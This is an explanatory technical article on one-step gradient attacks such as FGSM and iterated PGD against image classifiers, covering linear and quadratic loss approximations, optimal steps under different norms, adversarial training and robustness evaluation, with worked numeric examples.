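# One-step gradient attacks as first-order approximations, and the effect of loss curvature

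## Classifiers, losses and gradient attacks

A one-step gradient attack alters an image once to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, and then shifts all the pixels at once in the direction that should raise the loss. The standard example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

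That single step would be the most damaging one available if the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, but for a neural network the loss bends between the original image and the altered one. Depending on how it bends, one step can do nearly as much damage as an attack that takes many steps, do much less, or even make the classifier more confident in the right answer.

### The classifier and its loss

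An image classifier is a function from a long list of numbers, the pixel values, to one score per class. Researchers call these raw scores logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, like most of the field, treat as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. Suppose a three-class network assigns a photo of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for car. The softmax probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the network predicts "cat".

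The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss on the cat photo is 0.143. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss over the training images small. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to make the loss large, because the loss rises only when the correct label's probability falls, and if that probability falls far enough, another class overtakes it. With K classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. A loss above log K means that the correct class has less than 1/K, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. If the attacker changes the cat photo so that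 the logits become 2.5, 3 and 0, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.366, the loss rises to 1.005, and the network predicts "dog".

The attacker wants the classifier to give a wrong answer, but gradient attacks use the loss because it changes smoothly enough to have useful gradients, while the predicted class changes abruptly.

### Norms and the budget

If there were no limit on the changes, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original, and call the limit ε the budget. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

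Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale this to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 levels. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and the same goes for all the other values at the same time. (Some papers keep the original scale and write ε = 8 for the same thing.)

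*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard whose standard budgets for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos in ten classes, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. These budgets permit quite different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 limit. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget could instead change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ budget permits.

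### The input gradient and the linear approximation

The input gradient g is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute slopes with respect to the weights, also computes slopes with respect to the input, in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

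The first-order Taylor approximation consists of pretending that these slopes stay the same as the image changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ

Here gᵀδ is the sum of each pixel's slope multiplied by that pixel's change. For an image with a single pixel, the approximation would be the tangent line to the loss curve, and for thousands of pixels it is a flat surface that touches the loss surface at the original image x. Where the loss is smooth, the error shrinks faster than the perturbation does, so the approximation is very accurate for tiny perturbations. Whether a change of 8/255 to each of 3,072 values is small enough varies between networks and has to be tested. The next term in the Taylor series, which involves the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), describes how the slopes change as the perturbation is applied.

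### From one costly search to many cheap steps

The first attacks on deep networks used iterative optimisation rather than a single linear approximation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched over the weighting. This worked on every image they tried, but each image needed its own optimisation run. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that so much computation made it impractical to train networks on such images. They proposed FGSM, which computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign at that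 pixel. Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation. Two years later Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the FGSM step many times at a small size, which caused more errors than a single step except when ε was very large.

The advantage of iterating depended on whether the attack pushed the image towards a wrong class or away from the correct one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, measured this on ImageNet, a dataset of photos in a thousand classes. At ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, one step towards the class the network ranked last cut a standard network's accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2%, and the iterated version cut it to 1.8%. Iterating helped far less when the attack pushed away from the correct class. Plain FGSM caused errors on roughly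 63% to 69% of images over a range of budgets, against about 74% for its iterated counterpart at ε = 8.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the iterated attack into what is now the standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly confusing, since the attacker climbs the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

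1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image. (Some versions start at the image itself.)
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project back into the budget: if a value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it to the nearest value that doesn't. Also keep it within the valid range for pixels.
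5. Go back to 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For an ℓ2 budget, the small step follows the gradient instead of its signs, and projection shrinks the perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer. Because the start is random, an attacker can run the procedure several times and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

If each slope had the same sign everywhere within the budget, PGD with enough steps would end at the same image that FGSM reaches in one. The extra steps help only because PGD recomputes the gradient after the image has moved.

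Mądry and colleagues used PGD as a training tool as well. They wrote adversarial training as a minimum over the weights θ of a maximum over perturbations:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. In practice, the trainer approximates the inner maximum by attacking each batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ordinary networks under PGD, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss fell steadily during training. Using FGSM in place of PGD amounts to solving a linearised version of the inner maximisation. This takes much less computation, and whether it is good enough depends on how much the loss curves.

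The measured robustness of their 2017 CIFAR-10 network depended on the attack used to test it. Robustness is usually scored as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. The network had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten points. Every such score is only an upper bound, because a better attack may find a perturbation that the weaker one missed.

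Networks have become much more robust since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack is a stricter test than twenty steps of PGD, so comparing the second figure directly with the 2017 result understates the improvement. Part of the remaining gap may come from the altered images rather than the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model with 73.71% accuracy under the same test, and people also failed to classify many of the altered images that the model got wrong.

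### Predicted, realised and attainable gain

Arguments about whether one step is "enough" tend to run together three different quantities, all of them increases in the loss:

- The predicted gain of a perturbation δ is gᵀδ, the increase according to the linear approximation.
- The realised gain is L(x + δ) − L(x), the increase that the perturbation in fact causes.
- The attainable gain is the largest realised gain of any perturbation within the budget.

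In the cat photo example, the loss rose from 0.143 to 1.005, a realised gain of 0.86. Suppose the linear approximation had predicted a gain of 1.2 for that perturbation, and PGD then found another perturbation within the same budget that raised the loss by 1.5. The attainable gain would then be at least 1.5. Whether the prediction is an overestimate depends on which gain it is compared with, since 1.2 is higher than the realised gain but lower than the attainable one.

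Nobody can compute the attainable gain for realistic networks. Croce and colleagues note that finding exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) takes the common approach of running an iterated attack and treating its result as a lower bound on the attainable gain.

Evidence on how tight that bound is comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later reached higher losses on Mądry's models with a version of PGD that adapts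 its step size. The improvement was modest, with average robust accuracy over 43 models falling from 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the overall scale of the logits lowered it to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the method of maximizing it.

The first-order approximation can underestimate how much a single step raises the loss if the loss curves upwards along the step. The step may also raise the loss less than the best allowed perturbation would, which makes a network look more robust than it is. The ten-point gap on Mądry's network is an example of this second problem.

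Overestimation is more restricted, because the attainable gain is a maximum and no perturbation within the budget can exceed it on the same model. This holds for every image and therefore for averages over images. A claim that FGSM overestimates a model's vulnerability, or that it beats an iterated attack, can only mean one of the following.

The linear prediction gᵀδ may overestimate how much the perturbation increases the loss, because the loss flattens or turns down along the step. This overestimate does not make the perturbation more damaging.

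The iterated attack in the comparison may also have been weak. In Kurakin and colleagues' physical-world paper, the iterated attack stopped improving at budgets above about 48 levels out of 255, while FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero at 128, by which point it had made the images unrecognisable even to people. The FGSM image was within the iterated attack's budget, but the small steps never reached anything as damaging. Weak iterated attacks are also common at ordinary budgets. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into the AutoAttack test and ran it on more than 50 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. One cause was a fixed step size, and another was the loss. On one CIFAR-10 model, the logits were so large that the softmax probability of the correct class was practically 1,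 almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero, and 100 steps of PGD made no progress. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it made the attack work again.

The remaining possibility is that the attacker computed the perturbation on one model and used it on another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that many perturbations also fool networks other than the one they were computed on, including networks trained on entirely different images. The relevant maximum is then the second model's attainable gain, which neither attack has searched for. An iterated attack can easily beat FGSM on the model that supplied the gradients and still do worse than FGSM on the other. Kurakin and colleagues observed this pattern on ImageNet, where their multi-step perturbations transferred less well than their single-step ones.

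## The single step as the exact answer to a linear problem

Under the linear approximation, the loss on the altered image is L(x) + gᵀδ. The attacker can't change L(x), so the attack only has to maximize gᵀδ within the budget. This problem has an exact closed-form solution for the usual norms, and FGSM is the solution for the ℓ∞ norm.

### The best step for each norm

An ℓ∞ budget limits every pixel value separately. Since gᵀδ is a sum with one term gᵢδᵢ per pixel value, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The most that a term can contribute is ε|gᵢ|, which takes a move of ε upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives the FGSM formula:

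δ = ε sign(g), with predicted gain ε Σᵢ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of g, is the sum of the absolute slopes. The step uses only the sign of each slope, not its size, because each pixel has its own limit of ε. Moving a pixel with a slope of 0.001 by the full ε adds a little to the total and doesn't reduce how far a pixel with a slope of 6 can move. The step uses the full budget because the predicted gain is proportional to ε, so a linear function has no maximum that a larger step could overshoot.

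All the pixels share a single ℓ2 budget, so the sizes of the slopes matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it reaches this bound when δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of ε‖g‖₂.

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Changing pixel i by one unit raises the predicted loss by at most |gᵢ|, so the attacker should use the whole budget ε on the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|, for a predicted gain of ε maxᵢ|gᵢ|. If several pixels tie for the largest |gᵢ|, any division of the budget among them gives the same predicted gain, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

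For an image with three pixels, slopes g = (6, −3, 2) and ε = 0.07, the three answers are:

| Norm of the budget | Best step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.07, −0.07, 0.07) | 0.77 |
| ℓ2 | (0.06, −0.03, 0.02) | 0.49 |
| ℓ1 | (0.07, 0, 0) | 0.42 |

All three are cases of one rule. The dual norm of g is the largest value of gᵀv over all vectors v of norm at most 1, so the best predicted gain for any norm is ε times the dual norm of g. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives the vector that attains the maximum, which as an attack step is

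δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

Setting q = 2 gives the ℓ2 step and q = 1 gives FGSM. As q grows, more of the perturbation budget goes to the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude, and as q → ∞, all of it does.

The result of comparing two single-step attacks therefore depends on the norm used to measure their size. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) derives the same three steps and tests two of them on a small convolutional network that classified MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 99.1% accuracy. When the sign step and the gradient step had the same ℓ2 length, the gradient step lowered accuracy much more, as the linear approximation predicts. A sign step of ℓ2 length r moves each of n pixels by r/√n, so its predicted gain is r‖g‖₁/√n, which is never more than the gradient step's r‖g‖₂. When the two steps have the same ℓ∞ length instead,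 the sign step's predicted gain is at least as large as the gradient step's.

A lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) bounds how far the single step, which relies on a linear approximation, falls short of the largest increase in loss attainable with perturbation size ε. For both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, this shortfall is at most a term of order ε², whose constant depends on how strongly the loss curves. Halving ε roughly halves the increase in loss but cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter.

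### Clipping to valid pixel values

A step may push some pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so attack code normally computes the step and then clips each value to that range.

Clipping the FGSM step to the valid pixel range still solves the linear problem exactly. Each pixel value has its own allowed interval, which is shorter near black or white, and the best choice is the upper end if the slope is positive and the lower end if it is negative. The predicted gain drops below ε‖g‖₁ because a black pixel with a negative slope, for example, can't get any darker and so contributes nothing.

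With an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, clipping leaves part of the budget unused. For the slopes (6, −3, 2) again, with an ℓ1 budget of 1 and pixel values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the unclipped answer is to raise the first pixel by 1. That pixel can rise by only 0.4, so the gain after clipping is 2.4. The attacker gains 4.1 by raising the first pixel by 0.4, lowering the second by 0.5 and using the last 0.1 to raise the third. *Mind the box* (2021) derives this kind of step for ℓ1 attacks in general. The step changes more pixels than the textbook answer, which changes only one, and the number depends on both the gradient and the image.

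### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

For one common classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation even though the loss isn't linear. Logistic regression separates two classes with a single linear score, wᵀx + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Write the correct label y as +1 or −1, and let s = y(wᵀx + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss is then

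L = log(1 + e^(−s))

The proof that FGSM is optimal takes three steps:

1. The image affects the loss only through s, and the loss rises whenever s falls. The attacker therefore wants the lowest possible s.
2. A perturbation changes s by y wᵀδ. Within an ℓ∞ budget the lowest reachable value is s − ε‖w‖₁, at δ = −εy sign(w).
3. The input gradient is g = −y w/(1 + e^s). The denominator is positive, so sign(g) = −y sign(w), and the FGSM step is exactly the δ of step 2.

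This holds for any ε, so PGD can't find a better perturbation. The predicted gain in loss can still be far off, even though the perturbation is exact. If s = 2 and ε‖w‖₁ = 3, the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.36, but the loss rises by 1.19 because its slope gets steeper as s falls. The proof also requires the loss to depend on a single score, which isn't the case with three or more classes.

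Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Because FGSM is exact here, this is the true worst case for that budget. The budget is large, about eight times the 8/255 that is standard for CIFAR-10. They defended it on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the altered digits.

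### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

FGSM came out of a theory about why small perturbations fool neural networks at all. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are too linear, in roughly these steps:

1. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the pixel range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer for two images that differ by less than this at every pixel.
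2. A linear unit with weights w responds to a perturbation with a change of wᵀδ in its activation. The best ℓ∞ perturbation, ε sign(w), changes the activation by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight.
3. The budget ε does not grow with n, but εmn does. With enough inputs, invisible changes add up to a large one.
4. Neural networks are close to linear by design, because near-linear networks are easier to train. ReLU units are linear on each side of zero, maxout units output the largest of several linear functions, and engineers tune sigmoid units to stay in the range where they are almost linear.
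5. A perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should therefore damage a neural network as well.

With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the activation changes by 4.8. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each input's change at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical change would be around 0.09 (assuming weights of equal size). This explains how a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same size that follows the gradient.

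Unlike the second step, which is arithmetic, the fourth is a claim about real networks and needs evidence. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM-altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. The researchers also moved one digit along its FGSM direction and plotted the logits, which formed segments that looked straight. They then tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. FGSM caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%.

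Agreement between models was further evidence, since different models should make the same mistakes if networks resemble linear classifiers. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

The error rates show that, for most digits, the gradient at the original image is a good enough guide to a damaging perturbation. They are much weaker evidence that the loss is close to linear. A step can raise the loss a great deal even on a strongly curved surface, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a direction needs only a positive dot product with the gradient to work, if ε is large enough. They did not compare the predicted gain in loss with the actual gain. The error rates also do not set an upper limit on the attainable gain. Later researchers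 tested near-linearity more directly by counting the linear regions that a perturbation crosses.

### Does high dimension make classifiers fragile?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that linear models have adversarial examples but rejected the explanation for them. They pointed out that the activation wᵀx, like the perturbation's effect on it, is a sum over n inputs. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, the activation grows in proportion to the perturbation's effect.

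They checked this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a support vector machine (SVM), another kind of linear classifier, on each version. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of digits. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both equal a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel, so increasing the number of inputs about fifty times did not make the digits easier to attack.

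Their second counterexample was a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained SVM put almost no weight on the noise. An attacker who follows its gradient has to turn the right half from black to white, at which point a person would also say the image had changed class.

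If linearity and high dimension aren't sufficient, something else must bring the boundary close to the images. Tanay and Griffin proposed that real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images, and that a classifier's boundary can tilt along directions in which the images barely vary. This tilt hardly affects accuracy, but it brings the boundary so close to the images that a tiny perturbation in a low-variance direction can push an image across. In one of their calculations, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

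A theorem in the textbook by Petersen and Zech (2025), *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, makes the role of tilting precise. Suppose that the trained classifier and the correct rule are both linear, and that they agree on an image. Let D be the distance from the image to the correct boundary, d the distance to the classifier's boundary, and φ the angle between the two weight vectors. A step just across the classifier's boundary produces an adversarial example whenever

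D > d |cos φ|

In the black-and-white problem, the two boundaries practically coincide, so D = d, cos φ = 1 and the condition fails. Tilting the classifier reduces both d and cos φ, which makes the condition easy to meet. The same reasoning applies to a ReLU network as long as the step stays within one linear region and doesn't change the correct answer.

FGSM is still the solution to the linear problem. But we can't predict from εmn alone which classifiers will be fragile, because fragility also depends on the size of the activation and on the weights learned in training.

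Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found another gap in the argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The formula εmn grows in proportion to n only if m stays fixed, but in practice m shrinks as n grows. Standard initialisation gives the weights of a unit with n inputs a variance proportional to 1/n, so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, and the total effect of a sign perturbation is proportional to ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n.

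They proved that the same √d law holds for deep fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and for every ℓp norm if the budget keeps the change per pixel constant. The proof assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights, that the weights have mean zero and variance 2/(number of inputs), that weights in different layers are independent, and that distinct weights of the same unit are uncorrelated. These assumptions hold, exactly or nearly, for a freshly initialised network but fail after training. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, because their shortcut connections break the variance assumption.

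The researchers therefore tested trained networks too. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. The average ‖g‖₁ still grew in proportion to √d, and the larger images were easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training with PGD slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

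This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who also enlarged their images and saw no effect. Regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards small weights or gradients, probably explains much of the difference. Tanay and Griffin regularised their SVMs fairly strongly (they mention that less regularisation gives a lower error rate), and strong enough regularisation also removed the effect of dimension in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks. If this explanation is right, the growth with dimension comes from how people initialise and train networks and isn't inevitable for high-dimensional images.

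### Training on FGSM examples as a gradient penalty

The formula for the predicted gain also gives a first account of what happens when a network trains on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mixture of the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. Replacing the second loss with its linear approximation gives

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + ε sign(g)) ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

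Training on the FGSM images alone doubles the extra term to ε‖g‖₁. Either way, the network trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the total steepness of the loss around each image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the rule for attacks bounded in any norm, where the penalty is the dual norm of g. For ℓ2 attacks, this is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalise.

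Training on the penalty directly requires differentiating the gradient, which takes a lot of computation. FGSM training avoids this by treating the perturbation as fixed while it updates the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues worried that training could not then account for how the perturbation would change with the update, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. To first order, this makes no difference where no slope is exactly zero, because a small enough change in the weights leaves all the signs unchanged, and the derivative of ‖g‖₁ is the same with the signs held fixed.

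For logistic regression, the worst-case loss is exactly log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − s)). The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But this term is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once s is much larger than ε‖w‖₁, whereas weight decay keeps penalizing the weights however large s is. The same contrast appeared in the maxout networks, where FGSM training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network with over 5% error on its training data.

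FGSM training lowered the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size lowered it only to 86.2%. Both tests used the one-step attack, so neither measured robustness to an iterated one.

To compare first-order methods with PGD, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with gradient penalties, single-step attacks or PGD, each at many strengths. The gradient penalty and the matching single-step training produced nearly the same curves for gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability, as the first-order formula predicts. PGD training gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. They concluded that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect, but the attacks in this comparison changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. The standard budget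 of 8 levels is about six times as large, so the loss can curve much more within it. The gradient norm ‖g‖₁ can then be small at the training image while the loss rises steeply a short distance away, and in some networks this pattern appears abruptly during single-step training.

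## The quadratic approximation and what the Hessian adds

The gradient at an image describes the loss at that one point, so it can't reveal a steep rise a short distance away. The quadratic approximation adds the next term of the Taylor series:

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. The diagonal entries describe how each pixel's slope changes with that pixel's own value, and the off-diagonal entries describe how pixels interact. For a CIFAR-10 image, H is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with about 9.4 million entries.

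An attacker who cares about a single direction v doesn't need all of them. The curvature along v is vᵀHv, which is positive if the loss bends upwards along v and negative if it bends downwards. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, obtain the product Hv from two gradients, one at the image and one a small distance h away:

Hv ≈ (∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)) / h

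FGSM moves the image by εs, where s = sign(g). Putting this step into the quadratic approximation gives a gain of

ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs

The first term is the gain predicted by the linear approximation. The second is the correction for curvature. Doubling the budget doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

Curvature can make the realised gain in loss differ from the first-order prediction ε‖g‖₁, and it can also make the one-step perturbation worse than the best one available. An inaccurate prediction doesn't matter to an attacker if the perturbation is still the best available. A defender who trains with ε‖g‖₁ as a penalty also needs the prediction to be accurate, because the penalty approximates the increase in loss under attack. To second order, sᵀHs determines the prediction error, but whether the perturbation is the best available depends on the rest of H.

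### How far to move along the FGSM direction

Suppose the attacker keeps the direction s but moves only a distance t per pixel. The gain is then t‖g‖₁ + ½t² sᵀHs. If sᵀHs is zero or positive, the gain keeps rising with t, and the full budget is best. If it is negative, the gain follows a parabola that rises, peaks and comes down again. Its slope, ‖g‖₁ + t sᵀHs, reaches zero at

t* = −‖g‖₁ / (sᵀHs)

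The best step length is t* if the budget allows it and ε otherwise. At t*, the gain is half of what the linear approximation predicts for that step. At 2t* the gain is back to zero, so an FGSM step with a budget above 2t* makes the classifier more confident in the right answer.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive this formula for use in adversarial training and estimate t* without forming the Hessian. They compute the gradient g′ after a trial step of length α and compare the slope along s before and after:

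t* = α / (1 − sᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

If the slope along s has dropped to 80% of its starting value after the trial step, the peak should lie at five times the trial length. If the slope has risen, the formula gives a negative number because the loss bends upwards, and the attacker should use the whole budget.

### Four loss surfaces with the same gradient

A two-pixel example shows how little we can learn from the gradient about the actual change in loss. With gradient g = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, the FGSM step is (0.5, 0.5), and the first-order prediction of the increase in loss is 0.75. Each row of the table adds a different second-order term to the same linear function.

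| Example | Second-order term | Gain from FGSM | Attainable gain | Best perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | none | 0.75 | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Low forecast | +4δ₁δ₂ | 1.75 | 1.75 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Overshoot | −4δ₁² | −0.25 | 0.3125 | (0.125, 0.5) |
| Wrong corner | −4δ₁δ₂ | −0.25 | 1.25 | (0.5, −0.5) |

When the loss has no curvature, FGSM finds the best allowed perturbation, and the linear approximation predicts the increase in loss exactly. In the low-forecast example, raising either pixel makes the loss steeper in the other. The linear approximation therefore predicts less than half of the resulting increase in loss, but no allowed perturbation increases the loss more than FGSM's does.

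In the overshoot example, the slope of the first pixel is 1 − 8δ₁, which turns negative once that pixel has moved past 0.125. The second pixel's slope is constant, so the best perturbation moves the first pixel by 0.125 and the second by the full 0.5. Shortening the whole FGSM step only partly helps, because it also reduces the second pixel's movement unnecessarily. Here sᵀHs = −8, so t* = 1.5/8 = 0.1875, and the gain at that length is 0.14, less than half of the attainable gain.

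The wrong-corner example also has sᵀHs = −8, and FGSM again lowers the loss by 0.25. But the best perturbation here uses the full budget on both pixels and moves the second one down instead of up. The loss's slope with respect to the second pixel is 0.5 − 4δ₁, which is positive at the original image but turns negative once the first pixel has increased by more than 0.125. FGSM uses the sign at the original image, which is wrong for most of the step.

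In these last two examples, the quadratic approximation is the same everywhere along the FGSM direction, but the attainable gain is four times as large in one as in the other. An experiment that only moves the image along that direction therefore can't distinguish them. A plot of the loss along the FGSM direction can show that the step overshoots, but it can't show how much a better attack would increase the loss.

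FGSM is optimal for a quadratic loss if no pixel's slope can change sign within the budget. After a perturbation δ, the slope of pixel i is gᵢ + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, and the sum can't exceed ε Σⱼ|Hᵢⱼ| in size. If |gᵢ| is larger than this bound for every pixel, all the slopes keep their signs, and each pixel should move by the full ε in the direction of its original slope. Pixels with small slopes are the most likely to fail this test, yet FGSM moves them as far as the others. FGSM can still be optimal when the test fails. In the low-forecast example, the first pixel has a slope of 1 against a possible change of 2, but FGSM is optimal because the interaction changes the slopes in a direction that favors its step.

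### How small steps reach the other corner

In the wrong-corner example, PGD succeeds because it reads the slopes again after each move. Suppose it starts at the original image and moves each pixel by 0.1 per step, according to the sign of its slope:

| Steps taken | Perturbation | Slopes there | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.11 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.14 |
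| 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, −0.7) | 0.23 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0) | (1, −1.1) | 0.40 |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.1) | (1.4, −1.5) | 0.65 |
| 9 | (0.5, −0.5) | (3, −1.5) | 1.25 |

The first two steps follow the FGSM direction. By then the second pixel's slope has turned negative, so PGD starts decreasing that pixel while it keeps increasing the first. After the fifth step the first pixel is at its limit, and projection holds it there while the second keeps moving until PGD reaches the best corner at the ninth step.

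PGD can also stop at a local maximum that isn't the best point in the permitted square. If the random start is (−0.3, 0.3), the slopes are −0.2 and 1.7, and PGD moves to the corner (−0.5, 0.5), where the gain is 0.75. Both slopes there point out of the square, so no small step within it increases the gain. Using several random starts makes this failure less likely but can't rule it out.

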